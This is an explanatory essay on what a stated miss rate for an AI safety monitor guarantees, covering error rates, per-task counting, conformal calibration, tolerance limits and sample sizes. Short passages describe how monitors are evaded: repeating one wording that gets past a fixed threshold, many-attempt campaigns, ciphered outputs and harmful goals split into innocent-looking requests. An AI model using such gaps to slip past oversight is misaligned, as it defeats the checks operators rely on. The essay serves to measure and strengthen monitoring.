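# What a stated miss rate for an AI safety monitor promises a single deployment

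## What a monitor's miss rate measures

In AI safety, a monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those whose score reaches a threshold. The company that runs the system can then block a flagged item, send it to a human reviewer or close the user's account. Such monitors are now standard on the most capable language models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which cites the system cards (safety documents) that companies publish with their models. People often summarize how well a monitor works in one sentence, such as "the monitor misses 1% of dangerous outputs."

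A stated miss rate of 1% can be true without telling a customer how often the monitor will miss dangerous outputs in their deployment. The rate depends on which outputs were judged dangerous and on whether misses are counted per message, per conversation or per task. It is also an average over some set of outputs, and possibly over a set of monitors. A customer's deployment is one monitor with a fixed threshold running on one stream of traffic, and the average may not describe it.

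### From score to flag

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop, and its work leaves a transcript of messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by which part of the transcript it reads, after which messages it runs, and how it computes a suspicion score. In the paper's tests, the score runs from 1 to 10. The monitor flags the transcript at the first message whose score reaches a threshold, which the operator sets by how many false alarms human reviewers can handle. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a signal that measures safety, so the alarm goes off the first time the signal falls below the threshold.

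Lowering the monitor's threshold for suspicion makes it flag more messages, so it misses fewer harmful ones and raises more false alarms. A monitor that flags every message has a miss rate of zero. A low miss rate is therefore very easy to achieve if the false-alarm rate can be ignored.

### Two error rates

Suppose a company tests a monitor on 200 dangerous outputs and a million harmless ones, with these (invented) results:

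| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 198 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 995,000 |
| Total | 200 | 1,000,000 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous items that the monitor fails to flag, here 2 out of 200, or 1%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 5,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.5%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 1,505 misbehaving and 1,505 benign responses, gives the two rates as FN/(TP + FN) and FP/(TN + FP). P means flagged and N means not flagged, while T means that verdict was right and F means it was wrong. Many papers report recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate.

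Each rate uses only one column of the table. Adding nine million harmless outputs to the test would make the false-alarm rate extremely precise, but the miss rate would still rest on 2 misses out of 200. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) likewise explains that when a guarantee holds for each label separately, the sample size that matters is the number of examples with that label. With only 200 examples, a monitor whose true miss rate was 2%, double the figure in the table, would still miss two or fewer about 24% of the time, assuming the examples are independent.

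Figures that mix the columns can mislead. A monitor that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 200 of the 1,000,200 items, giving it an accuracy of 99.98% despite a miss rate of 100%. F1, a popular score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the mix of dangerous and harmless outputs. The monitor in the table has an F1 of about 0.07, but on a benchmark with 200 dangerous and 200 harmless outputs it would get about 0.99, because it would wrongly flag only one harmless output. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason, and report recall with the false-alarm rate held below 10%.

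### Whose labels, and which dangers

To fill the left-hand column, someone had to label 200 outputs as dangerous, and that label can mean quite different things. In one experiment by Schirmer and colleagues, "unsafe" means a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and OpenAI's language model o3-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with the known solution. In another, it means that testers tried to provoke harmful replies in a conversation and the attack was rated successful enough.

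Yang and colleagues regard the lack of reliably labeled data as the main obstacle to measuring monitors. For harmful question-and-answer exchanges, they reused older annotations in which people had recorded which replies they preferred. For specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of solving it, two experts reviewed each response independently, and it counted as gaming only if both agreed. This rule makes the labels more trustworthy but probably makes the test easier, because it doesn't count responses that divided the experts as gaming, and those are presumably among the hardest for a monitor too. Pramod and colleagues add that no list of harms can be complete in advance, so benchmark results likely overstate how safe a system is in use.

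A monitor's miss rate depends on the mix of harmful requests in the test set, even if every label is right. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) ran monitors at fixed thresholds on harmful requests and split the results by whether the protected model refused or answered. The monitors caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. Removing the refused requests from the test set, which is reasonable if the concern is harm that actually gets out, therefore raises each monitor's miss rate even though the monitor is unchanged.

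### What counts as one miss

Suppose an agent needs ten harmful steps to finish a task, and a monitor misses each step half the time. Its per-step miss rate is 50%. Its per-task miss rate is the chance that it misses all ten steps, because a single flag is enough to stop the agent. If the misses are independent, that chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they always occur together, it is 50%. A company that knows only the per-step rate cannot tell which case applies to it.

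The high end is of some concern because the ten steps come from one agent pursuing one plan, usually in one style, and the same scoring function rates all of them. Whatever caused the monitor to miss step one is probably still present at step two.

False alarms, unlike misses, become more likely over a whole task as the number of checks grows. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 40.1% per task if a harmless task gives the monitor ten independent chances to go off, and 64.2% if it gives twenty. If the checks aren't independent, the ten-check figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao argues that more data on single checks doesn't narrow this range, so the tester has to measure false alarms per task.

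Counting by a larger unit, such as a campaign instead of an attempt, can also raise the miss rate. Suppose an attacker can make a hundred separate attempts, needs only one to get through, and keeps the account after being caught. If the monitor misses 1% of attempts and the misses are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one attempt past it, which makes the miss rate per campaign 63%.

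A miss rate also depends on when a flag still counts as a catch. Pramod and colleagues describe an agent that commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 of a transcript, collects passwords from the replies, and mails them to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 comes after the harm is complete, yet it still counts as a catch under ordinary recall. They propose counting only flags that fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the goal. By that measure, all the monitors they tested did poorly on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests.

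### Calibration sets and exchangeability

To choose the threshold, a company can set aside a calibration set of labelled examples that it did not use to train the monitor. Only the dangerous examples in this set matter for the miss rate. The company sorts the scores of these n dangerous examples from lowest to highest and takes the k-th lowest as the threshold. If no scores are tied, the monitor misses the k − 1 dangerous examples that score below the threshold. With n = 200 and k = 3, it misses two, or 1%.

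So far, the 1% describes only the 200 old examples. Concluding anything about the next dangerous output requires an assumption that links it to those examples. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the examples, old and new together, are equally likely to appear in any order. The new output's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 201 ranks (again ignoring ties), and the simplest guarantee requires only this.

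Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because each transcript drawn is no longer there for the next draw. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability is enough for guarantees that average over calibration sets, but that a confidence statement about the one calibration set a company drew requires independence.

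Either assumption fails if the calibration examples came from hired testers in the spring and the dangerous outputs come from real attackers in the autumn. This difference between the calibration data and the data in use is called distribution shift. Statisticians also describe the guarantees in this area as distribution-free, which means that they hold whatever distribution the examples come from. The calibration data and the data in use must still share that distribution, so a distribution-free guarantee does not protect against shift.

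### Three guarantees that all mention 1%

Had the company collected a different 200 dangerous examples, it would have ended up with a different threshold, and so with a monitor that has a different true miss rate. Call the target miss rate e, and the true miss rate of the monitor in use t. There are two things one might average over: the calibration sets that the company might have drawn, and the dangerous inputs that might arrive. (An "input" here is whatever the monitor receives, including another model's output.)

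A marginal guarantee bounds the mean of t across all possible calibration sets by e, but doesn't specify how t is spread around that mean. With e = 1%, the guarantee can hold even if 99 companies in 100 get a monitor that misses nothing and the hundredth gets one that misses everything. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, use this extreme case to show how much a marginal guarantee permits, and prove that some calibration methods can come close to it. A plain threshold set on many independent examples cannot produce such an extreme split, but its t still varies from one calibration set to the next.

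A calibration-conditional guarantee averages over inputs only. Under it, t is at most e with probability at least 1 − d over the draw of the calibration set. If d is 5% and e is 1%, then on average at least 95 of 100 companies that follow the procedure will have a monitor whose true miss rate is 1% or less. No company can tell from the guarantee whether its own monitor's miss rate is higher than that. Schirmer and colleagues implement both this version and the marginal one, and note that the stronger, calibration-conditional version requires a more cautious threshold and, typically, a larger calibration set.

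Even for a lucky company, t is still an average over dangerous inputs. If 1% of the dangerous outputs are in some cipher, a monitor that misses all of them and catches everything else has a true miss rate of 1%. An input-conditional guarantee would rule this out because it bounds the chance of a miss for each dangerous input.

The distinction between these guarantees goes back to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2018), which first appeared as a conference paper in 2012. It covers a family of classifiers that output a set of possible labels and err when the true label is not in the set. Their error rate can be conditional on the training data (T), the object to be classified (O), its true label (L), or any combination of the three, which makes eight notions of validity, counting the one with no conditions. Conditioning on something means holding it fixed instead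 of averaging over it. For a monitor, the object is the output under review, the label is "dangerous" or "harmless", and the training data include the calibration set.

A miss rate is already conditional on the label, because it covers only dangerous items. In Vovk's notation, a marginal guarantee on the miss rate is therefore L, a calibration-conditional one is TL, and an input-conditional one is OL. Conditioning on the label alone can noticeably change the error rates. When Vovk calibrated a spam detector to a 5% error rate without separating the labels, its errors over eight runs averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.64% on ordinary email and 9.06% on spam. After separate calibration for each label, the rates were 5.10% on ordinary email and 5.15% on spam.

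OL still treats the calibration set as random. Its probability is the chance, before a company draws its calibration examples, that the resulting threshold will be too high to catch this particular output. Once the company has drawn the examples and fixed the threshold (TOL in the scheme), the only randomness left to average over is in the monitor itself.

Many monitors give the same output the same score every time. That score either reaches the threshold or does not, so the monitor's miss rate on that output is 0 or 1. For such a monitor, "each dangerous output has at most a 1% chance of slipping through" is true only if the monitor catches every dangerous output. Monitors built by prompting a language model can give the same output different scores on different runs. Pramod and colleagues average several samples from the monitor to get each score, so a transcript close to the threshold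 may be caught on one run and missed on the next. Taking more samples narrows the band of transcripts for which this happens.

Outside that band, repeating an output doesn't make the monitor more likely to catch it. An attacker who finds one wording that gets past a fixed monitor can send it a thousand times, and the monitor will miss it every time. The company measured the 1% miss rate on the mix of dangerous outputs in its test, so that rate doesn't apply to an attacker who sends only the wording that works.

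## Theory: a guarantee averaged over possible calibration sets

The marginal guarantee is the easiest of the three to obtain. It follows from a symmetry argument that involves little more than counting, and it requires no assumption about how good the monitor is.

### The rank argument

Take a threshold at the k-th lowest of n dangerous calibration scores. With exchangeable examples and no ties, the score of a new dangerous output is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks in the combined list. The monitor misses the output exactly when its score is below the k-th lowest calibration score, which means that it holds one of the ranks from 1 to k. So

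P(miss) = k/(n + 1).

If scores are equal, we can break the ties at random, and the new score is still equally likely to hold each rank. Every miss still falls in ranks 1 to k, but the monitor flags any output in those ranks that ties with the threshold, so the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1).

To keep the average miss rate at or below a target e, the company sets k to the largest whole number no greater than e(n + 1). Vovk describes the reverse of this rule for a spam filter, where the k-th highest score among ordinary emails sets the threshold and the chance of mistaking an ordinary email for spam is at most e.

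The "+ 1" matters when n is small. With 200 dangerous examples and k = 3, the company's monitor missed 1% of the calibration set, but the bound for the next dangerous output is 3/201, or about 1.5%. To guarantee an average miss rate of at most 1%, the company has to use k = 2. With fewer than 99 dangerous examples, e(n + 1) is less than 1 at a 1% target, so no rank is available and the monitor has to flag everything. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 dangerous examples.

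A company with 100 dangerous transcripts can check the argument by holding out each transcript in turn, calibrating on the other 99 with k = 1, and seeing whether the monitor catches the one it held out. If the scores are all different, the monitor misses only the transcript with the lowest score. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, prove that a check of this kind is equivalent to the guarantee. A calibration rule that ignores the order of its examples has the marginal guarantee for all exchangeable data if and only if, for every possible set of n + 1 examples, the held-out misses total at most e(n + 1).

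### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

The rank argument is the core of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. A conformal predictor gives each candidate label a p-value, which measures how typical the new item would be among past items with that label, and outputs every label whose p-value exceeds e. To compute the p-value of "dangerous", a monitor counts the dangerous calibration examples that score no higher than the new output, adds one, and divides by n + 1. It flags the output if the p-value exceeds e, which is the same rule as using the k-th lowest score as a threshold.

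Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from hits and misses to any loss that has an upper limit B and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For a monitor, the loss could be the share of an agent's harmful steps that went unflagged, or a miss weighted by the damage it would do. The formula that Schirmer and colleagues use for misses, turned round so that a high score means danger, picks the largest threshold c for which

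n/(n + 1) × M(c) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ e,

where M(c) is the share of the n dangerous calibration examples that score below c. The second term counts the unseen output as if the monitor had already missed it. Multiplying through by n + 1 turns the condition into "misses on the calibration set, plus one, must not exceed e(n + 1)". The monitor may therefore miss at most k − 1 calibration examples, which puts the threshold at the k-th lowest score again.

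The proof for general losses starts with a hypothetical case in which the company knows the losses of all n + 1 examples, including the new one, and chooses the least cautious threshold at which their mean is at most e. This choice doesn't depend on which example is new, so by symmetry the new example's expected loss equals that mean. In reality the company doesn't know the new example's loss and fills in the worst possible value, B. This can only make the threshold more cautious, which never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most e.

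The method can fail at the last step, because a more cautious threshold can raise some losses, such as a combined penalty for misses and false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example of such a non-monotone loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

For misses, if no scores are equal, the method's average miss rate is less than 1/(n + 1) below the target. With more general losses, the average loss can fall further below the target. Bai and Ramdas found a correction that narrows this gap while keeping the same guarantee. In their image-classification test with a target of 15%, conformal risk control had an average loss of 14.21%. Repeated rounds of the correction brought it to 14.95%, and the average number of labels in the output fell from 10.77 to 8.92. A monitor that either catches or misses has little to gain from the correction, because in the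 hold-out check above it already misses k of the n + 1 examples, and k is the largest whole number the target allows.

### How the true miss rate varies

To see how far a single monitor's true miss rate t can be from the guaranteed average, we assume that the examples are independent draws from one source and that scores are continuous, so ties never happen.

Take n = 99 and k = 1, so that the threshold is the lowest of 99 dangerous scores and the average miss rate is exactly 1%. The true miss rate exceeds some value x only if none of the 99 examples came from the lowest-scoring fraction x of all dangerous outputs. Each example avoids that fraction with probability 1 − x, so

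P(t > x) = (1 − x)⁹⁹.

Of the monitors calibrated in this way, 37% have a true miss rate above the advertised 1%, about 13.5% have one above 2%, and 5% have one above 3%. Most monitors do better than the average, and half have a true miss rate below 0.7%. The mean is still 1% because the smaller number of bad calibrations have miss rates high enough to raise it.

For other values of k, t exceeds x when fewer than k of the n examples fall in the lowest-scoring fraction x. So t follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and when that equals e, its variance is e(1 − e)/(n + 2). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this in their textbook and show that ties can only shift the distribution towards lower miss rates. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the tail of this distribution determines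 how often a company gets an unlucky calibration set.

More calibration data narrows the distribution of miss rates. With n = 999 and k = 10, the average is still 1%, and the share of monitors above 2% drops from 13.5% to about 0.5%. But the share above 1% rises from 37% to about 46%, because the distribution becomes more symmetric around its mean. Even with more examples, nearly half of all monitors will miss more than 1% if the company sets the threshold for an average of exactly 1%. Keeping a large majority below 1% requires a lower threshold, which is how bounds with a stated confidence work.

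*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. In its example, the target error rate is 10%, and 1,000 points typically give a true rate between 8% and 12%. This recommendation works less well for monitors, whose targets are usually lower. With 1,000 points, the standard deviation of the true rate is about a tenth of the target when the target is 10%, but nearly a third when it's 1%. Matching the relative precision of the 10% case at a 1% target would take about 11,000 dangerous examples.

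Tighter requirements take many calibration examples, even at moderate targets. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates that at a 5% target, a company needs 7,278 calibration examples for a 95% chance that the true rate is within half a percentage point of the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses 100 calibration points and a 10% target to illustrate how much the true rate varies between calibration sets. It concludes that with so few points, the average across sets is no longer a relevant indicator of what one calibrated predictor will achieve.

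### Counting misses in one deployment

A customer will never observe t but may eventually learn how many dangerous items got through. Suppose two monitors each screen 100 dangerous items over a deployment's lifetime. One has a true miss rate known to be exactly 1%, and the other was calibrated on 99 examples as above.

| Misses among 100 dangerous items | True miss rate exactly 1% | Calibrated with n = 99, k = 1 |
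|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 25% |
| 2 | 18% | 13% |
| 3 or 4 | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.34% | 3.0% |

The expected number of misses is one in both columns. However, the calibrated monitor is more likely to have no misses, and it is also nearly nine times as likely to have five or more.

The second column comes from the rank argument, applied to 199 scores instead of 100. If we sort the 99 calibration examples and the 100 new items together from lowest to highest score, the monitor misses every new item that comes before the first calibration example. It misses none if the lowest score belongs to a calibration example, which has probability 99/199, or about 50%. It misses five or more if the five lowest scores all belong to new items, which has probability (100/199) × (99/198) × (98/197) × (97/196) × (96/195), or 3.0%.

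Both extremes become more likely because all 100 items face the same threshold. If the calibration set happened to include a dangerous example with a very low score, the threshold is low and the monitor is more likely to catch each item in the deployment. Without such an example, the threshold is higher and each item is more likely to slip through. Good and bad luck in calibration would cancel out across items if the company drew a new calibration set for each one, but they can't within a single deployment because every item depends on the same set.

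Marques derives the general formula, a Beta-Binomial distribution, and his proof also shows how one miss changes the chance of missing the next item. Before the deployment starts, the chance that the monitor misses any given dangerous item is 1 in 100. If it misses the first one, the chance for the second nearly doubles, to 2 in 101, because a miss is evidence that the threshold is too high. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) reaches the same distribution by another route. For a fixed calibration set, the number of errors is binomial, and averaging over the Beta distribution of the error rate makes it Beta-Binomial.

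If the company calibrates on harmless examples instead, false alarms are linked in the same way. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) notes that all decisions based on one calibration set are dependent, and that a small false-alarm risk per item can add up to a substantial number of false alarms when a system screens many items.

### The case for the marginal guarantee

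The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability, while the Beta distribution for t needs independent draws, and the difference can be extreme. Imagine that a company has a closed pool of exactly 100 dangerous transcripts, draws 99 of them at random for calibration with k = 1, and then runs the monitor on the one that is left. Once the 99 are known, so is the last one, and the monitor's miss rate on it is either 0 or 100%. The Beta distribution is completely wrong here, but the average is still 1%. (The table above survives with exchangeability alone, provided that all 199 items are exchangeable with one another.)

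Rank k also gives the highest threshold, and so the fewest false alarms, of any fixed-rank rule that guarantees an average miss rate no higher than the target. If the company moved its threshold up one rank, to k + 1, the average miss rate would exceed the target whenever the scores are all different.

The average is also a natural measure for an organisation that recalibrates often. Suppose a company draws 99 fresh dangerous examples every week and meets the same number of dangerous items each week. Over a year of 52 calibrations, its average true miss rate would usually be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. A company that runs separately calibrated monitors for many customers is in a similar position. The averaging works only if the examples are fresh, because reusing 90 of the 99 from one week to the next would also carry over most of the luck of the draw.

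Even for this company, the chance that at least one of its 52 weekly monitors has a true miss rate above 3% is about 93%. That is a problem if one week with a bad monitor could do most of the damage, but not if the harm from each miss is limited and the company only cares about the total.

### One deployment has one threshold

A single customer's true miss rate can differ from the average. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes the true rate as varying across calibration draws but says it "is fixed once calibration is completed". If the company calibrated a customer's monitor once, on 99 examples, that customer's rate is a single draw from the Beta distribution, and the same t applies to every dangerous item for as long as that threshold is in use.

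A guarantee averaged over calibration sets is easy to mistake for a guarantee about a single monitor. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used the rank rule to build a warning system for test pilots, with 50 simulated flights that became unsafe as the dangerous examples. They state that the probability of failing to warn the pilot in time is at most the rate the user chooses, and call this guarantee easy for a pilot to interpret. To test it, they built the monitor from ten different datasets and found that the average miss rate stayed below the target. That is the right test for a marginal guarantee, but a pilot flies with only one monitor, and its miss rate may be above the target. The spread among the ten miss rates may also differ from the Beta distribution, because Feldman and colleagues used the same 50 flights to build the classifier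 and to set its threshold.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrate a rule for when an autonomous system should switch to a safer controller. They state more explicitly that their guarantee for this step is marginal and that the success rate for a fixed calibration set may fall below the target.

How much the reply matters depends on how many dangerous items the deployment will meet and how the harm grows with the number of misses. If it meets only one, the spread of t makes no difference, because the chance of a miss before calibration is 1% whether t is certain or not. If it meets 100 and a single miss would be a disaster, the monitor with uncertain t is better, with a 50% chance of at least one miss instead of 63%. The spread hurts a customer who could tolerate a miss or two but not five. It also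 hurts anyone who has to state a miss rate for this particular monitor, because the average doesn't give that rate.

The average gives a weak bound on individual calibrations, through Markov's inequality. A miss rate can't be negative, so if more than half of all calibrations had a true miss rate above 2%, those alone would push the average above the 1% target. In general, at most 1/c of calibrations can have a true miss rate above c times the target, so at most a tenth can exceed ten times the target.

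This bound holds for any method with a marginal guarantee, and it doesn't need independent examples. It is very loose for the rank rule with independent draws. In the n = 99 example, 13.5% of monitors have a miss rate above twice the target, while the bound is 50%. But a customer who knows only that a monitor "misses at most 1% on average over calibrations", and not the method or the number of examples, can't improve on the bound, and would have to allow for a true miss rate of 20% to be 95% confident about the monitor in use.

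## Theory: a guarantee for the monitor that was actually calibrated

A customer who wants a limit on the miss rate of their own monitor needs a calibration-conditional guarantee, which requires t to be at most e with probability at least 1 − d over the draw of the calibration set. Statisticians solved this problem for factory output in the 1940s, long before anyone applied the solution to classifiers.

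### Tolerance limits

A manufacturer who measures a sample of parts may want to know the range that contains nearly all of the parts the factory makes. Walter Shewhart, who originated statistical quality control, raised the need for such limits, and the statistician Samuel Wilks provided a method in 1941, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008). Wilks showed that two measurements from the sample, such as the smallest and the largest, can serve as the limits. For any continuous distribution, a large enough sample gives a chosen probability that at least a chosen share of all parts falls between them. Wald and Wolfowitz's *Tolerance Limits for a Normal Distribution* instead sets the limits at a certain distance from the sample mean, which requires the measurements to follow a bell curve.

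For a monitor, the population is all the dangerous outputs it might have to score, and the measurement is the score. Only a lower limit is needed, and that limit is the monitor's threshold. The share of the population above the threshold is the recall, so a limit that covers 99% of dangerous outputs gives a 1% miss rate.

In 1942 Wilks also worked out how many members of a second sample would fall above a limit taken from the first. A customer who asks how many of the next 100 dangerous items the monitor will catch is asking the same question, and the number of misses follows a Beta-Binomial distribution.

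In 1943, Abraham Wald extended tolerance limits to several measurements at once. Tukey's *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions* (1947) built on Wald's principle and used a sample of n to divide the population into n + 1 blocks. With one score per output, the blocks are the gaps between neighbouring calibration scores and the two open ends. Each block contains 1/(n + 1) of the population on average, and the total share in k blocks follows the same Beta distribution whichever blocks are chosen. A monitor with its threshold at the k-th lowest score misses the outputs in the k lowest blocks.

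Proschan, in a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, describes two guarantees that tolerance limits can give. The interval may contain a given proportion of the population on average over repeated samples, or it may contain at least that proportion in a stated share of repeated samples. The first is the marginal guarantee, and the second is the calibration-conditional one. *Tolerance Regions* (Fraser and Guttman, 1956) treated limits of the first kind as a separate type, the "β-expectation" region, with its own criterion for a good one.

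Vovk shows that conformal calibration amounts to computing Wilks's limits on a classifier's scores. The same threshold is therefore a tolerance limit of both kinds, with a different miss rate for each.

### From the binomial distribution to a bound

Suppose again that scores are continuous and that the n dangerous examples are independent draws from one source. As before, the true miss rate exceeds e when fewer than k of the examples come from the lowest-scoring fraction e of all dangerous outputs. Each example comes from it with probability e, so the number that do has a binomial distribution, and

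P(t > e) = Σ C(n, i) × eⁱ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The company uses the largest k for which this probability is at most d. Vovk's Proposition 2b states this condition and shows that it is exact for continuous scores: if the sum is greater than d, the guarantee fails.

Proposition 2a in the same paper replaces the sum with a formula that is easier to use. If the company sets k for an average miss rate of e, then with probability at least 1 − d,

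t ≤ e + √(ln(1/d) / (2n)).

With 1,000 dangerous examples, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the formula gives a limit of 4.9%, while the binomial sum gives 1.6%. The formula is crude because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever that value is. The inequality must therefore hold even when misses are as common as catches, and the variance of a single draw is then about 25 times what it is at a 1% miss rate. Vovk also gives an intermediate formula that accounts for low rates, which gives a limit of 2.4%.

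The choice of formula can decide whether a company can offer a guarantee at all. To get a 1% limit from Proposition 2a, the company has to aim for an average of 1% minus the square-root term. At 95% confidence, that target is above zero only when n exceeds about 15,000, whereas the binomial sum allows a threshold with 299 examples. Bian and Barber restate the cruder square-root formula, and a company that used it in the 1,000-example case would publish a limit about three times as high as necessary.

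### How many dangerous examples a bound requires

The most cautious threshold that a calibration set can provide is its lowest dangerous score, k = 1. The binomial sum then has only one term, (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to at most d gives the smallest usable calibration set:

n ≥ log d / log(1 − e).

| Target miss rate | Minimum n for the average | Minimum n at 95% confidence | Minimum n at 99% confidence |
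|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more examples, but cutting the target miss rate to a tenth takes ten times as many.

The extra examples do improve the monitor. With 299 examples and k = 1, the average miss rate is 1/300, or 0.33%, and only about 0.2% of calibrations give a true miss rate above 2%. If such a monitor screens 100 dangerous items, it has a 75% chance of missing none and a 0.09% chance of missing five or more. With 99 examples, those chances were 50% and 3.0%.

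However, a company with only the minimum number of examples has to set its threshold at the lowest score among them. If the monitor gives one dangerous transcript a very low score, or a labeller has marked a harmless transcript as dangerous, the threshold drops to that transcript's score and the false-alarm rate may become unmanageable. At a 1% target and 95% confidence, the company needs 473 examples before it can use the second-lowest score instead, 628 for the third-lowest, 773 for the fourth and 913 for the fifth. Meeting these sample sizes does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate, which depends on how well the monitor separates dangerous outputs from harmless ones.

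Gao ran into the minimum sample size while calibrating monitors to limit false alarms rather than misses. For a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence, the formula requires 29 independent harmless tasks. In a test on a benchmark for web agents, only 23 were available, so the calibration procedure did not set a threshold. A monitor with no threshold never raises an alarm, so Gao did not count its false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

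The examples that count towards the minimum must be independent. Gao warns that repeated records from one task are not separate calibration samples. Suppose a company has 300 dangerous transcripts, made up of ten rewordings of each of 30 attacks, and the monitor gives all ten rewordings of an attack the same score. The company then has only 30 independent examples. If the monitor catches all 300 transcripts, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 9.5%. Treating the transcripts as 300 independent examples would wrongly lower that bound to 1%.

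### Setting a threshold and testing one

The binomial bound belongs to a family of methods in which the company first states its limit and then uses the calibration data to set the threshold. One such method, Neyman-Pearson classification, limits the more serious kind of error with stated confidence and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. Xin Tong and colleagues published a version in 2018 that picks the threshold by rank. Gao credits this line of work as the source of the ranks and minimum sample sizes that the false-alarm calibration uses.

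In 2021, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced a more general method called risk-controlling prediction sets. Like conformal risk control, it works for losses other than plain misses. For each possible threshold, the company uses the calibration data to compute an upper confidence limit on the expected loss. It then raises the threshold from the lowest value and stops just before the limit first exceeds e. For plain misses, the method gives the same result as a conformal tolerance limit, according to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*.

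The stated confidence holds even if the company tries thousands of thresholds on the same data, because the true loss never falls as the threshold rises. To end up with a bad monitor, the company has to reach the threshold where the true loss first exceeds e, which it can do only if the confidence limit at that threshold is too low. The chance of that is at most d, however many other thresholds the company tries.

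A company can also fix the threshold first, perhaps at a level its human reviewers can cope with, and then measure the miss rate on fresh dangerous examples. If the monitor misses m out of n, the upper limit on t is the miss rate at which m or fewer misses would have probability d. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval (1934). A monitor that misses 2 of 200 fresh examples has a measured miss rate of 1%, but at 95% confidence the upper limit on its true miss rate is 3.1%.

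If the monitor misses none of the n examples, the limit is 1 − d^(1/n). At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is almost 3. Catching all of 100 dangerous examples supports a limit of 3%, and catching all of 3,000 supports a limit of 0.1%.

Vovk points out that setting a threshold and testing one are closely related. A threshold at the k-th lowest score misses k − 1 of the calibration examples, and the upper limit on its true miss rate is the same as for a fixed monitor that misses k − 1 of n fresh examples. A company that calibrates chooses the number of misses in advance, so it knows the limit before scoring any examples. The scores then determine the threshold, and so affect the number of false alarms but not the limit. If the company instead tests a threshold it has already chosen, the number of misses is left to chance, and it learns the limit only from the results.

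A test with the minimum number of examples is hard to pass. A test of 299 examples supports a 1% limit only if the monitor catches every one. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails this test 78% of the time, and even one with a true miss rate of 0.1% fails 26% of the time. A company that expects its monitor to be only slightly better than the limit needs a much larger test.

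### Reusing the test examples

A company has to fix the scoring function before it uses the calibration or test examples, whether it is setting a threshold or testing one. Hennhöfer and colleagues state this condition for false alarms, explaining that old and new scores are comparable because the same rule, fitted only on separate training data, produced both.

Suppose a company tests 20 candidate monitors on the same 299 dangerous examples and deploys one that misses none. If every candidate has a true miss rate just above 1%, each has about a 5% chance of a perfect result. If their misses are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect result and the company falsely announces, "with 95% confidence", that the monitor's miss rate is at most 1%. The argument that justifies searching over thresholds doesn't apply here, because the candidates are not ordered from safest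 to least safe. Each additional candidate therefore raises the chance that one gets a perfect result by luck.

The simplest remedy is to choose a monitor on one set of examples and test the winner on another. Alternatively, the company can divide d by the number of candidates, so that all 20 limits hold at once with 95% confidence and it can deploy any of the monitors. This only roughly doubles the minimum, from 299 examples to 597, because n depends on the logarithm of d. By the same calculation, a company that calibrates a separate monitor for each of 100 customers, with 757 dangerous examples per customer, can be 95% confident that all 100 monitors have a true miss rate of at most 1%.

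Dividing d works only if the company has listed the candidates in advance. An engineer who reads the transcripts the monitor missed, patches the monitor and repeats the test has no such list, because each new version depends on the last result. Gao's confidence bound also doesn't cover a series of redeployments in which each responds to what came before.

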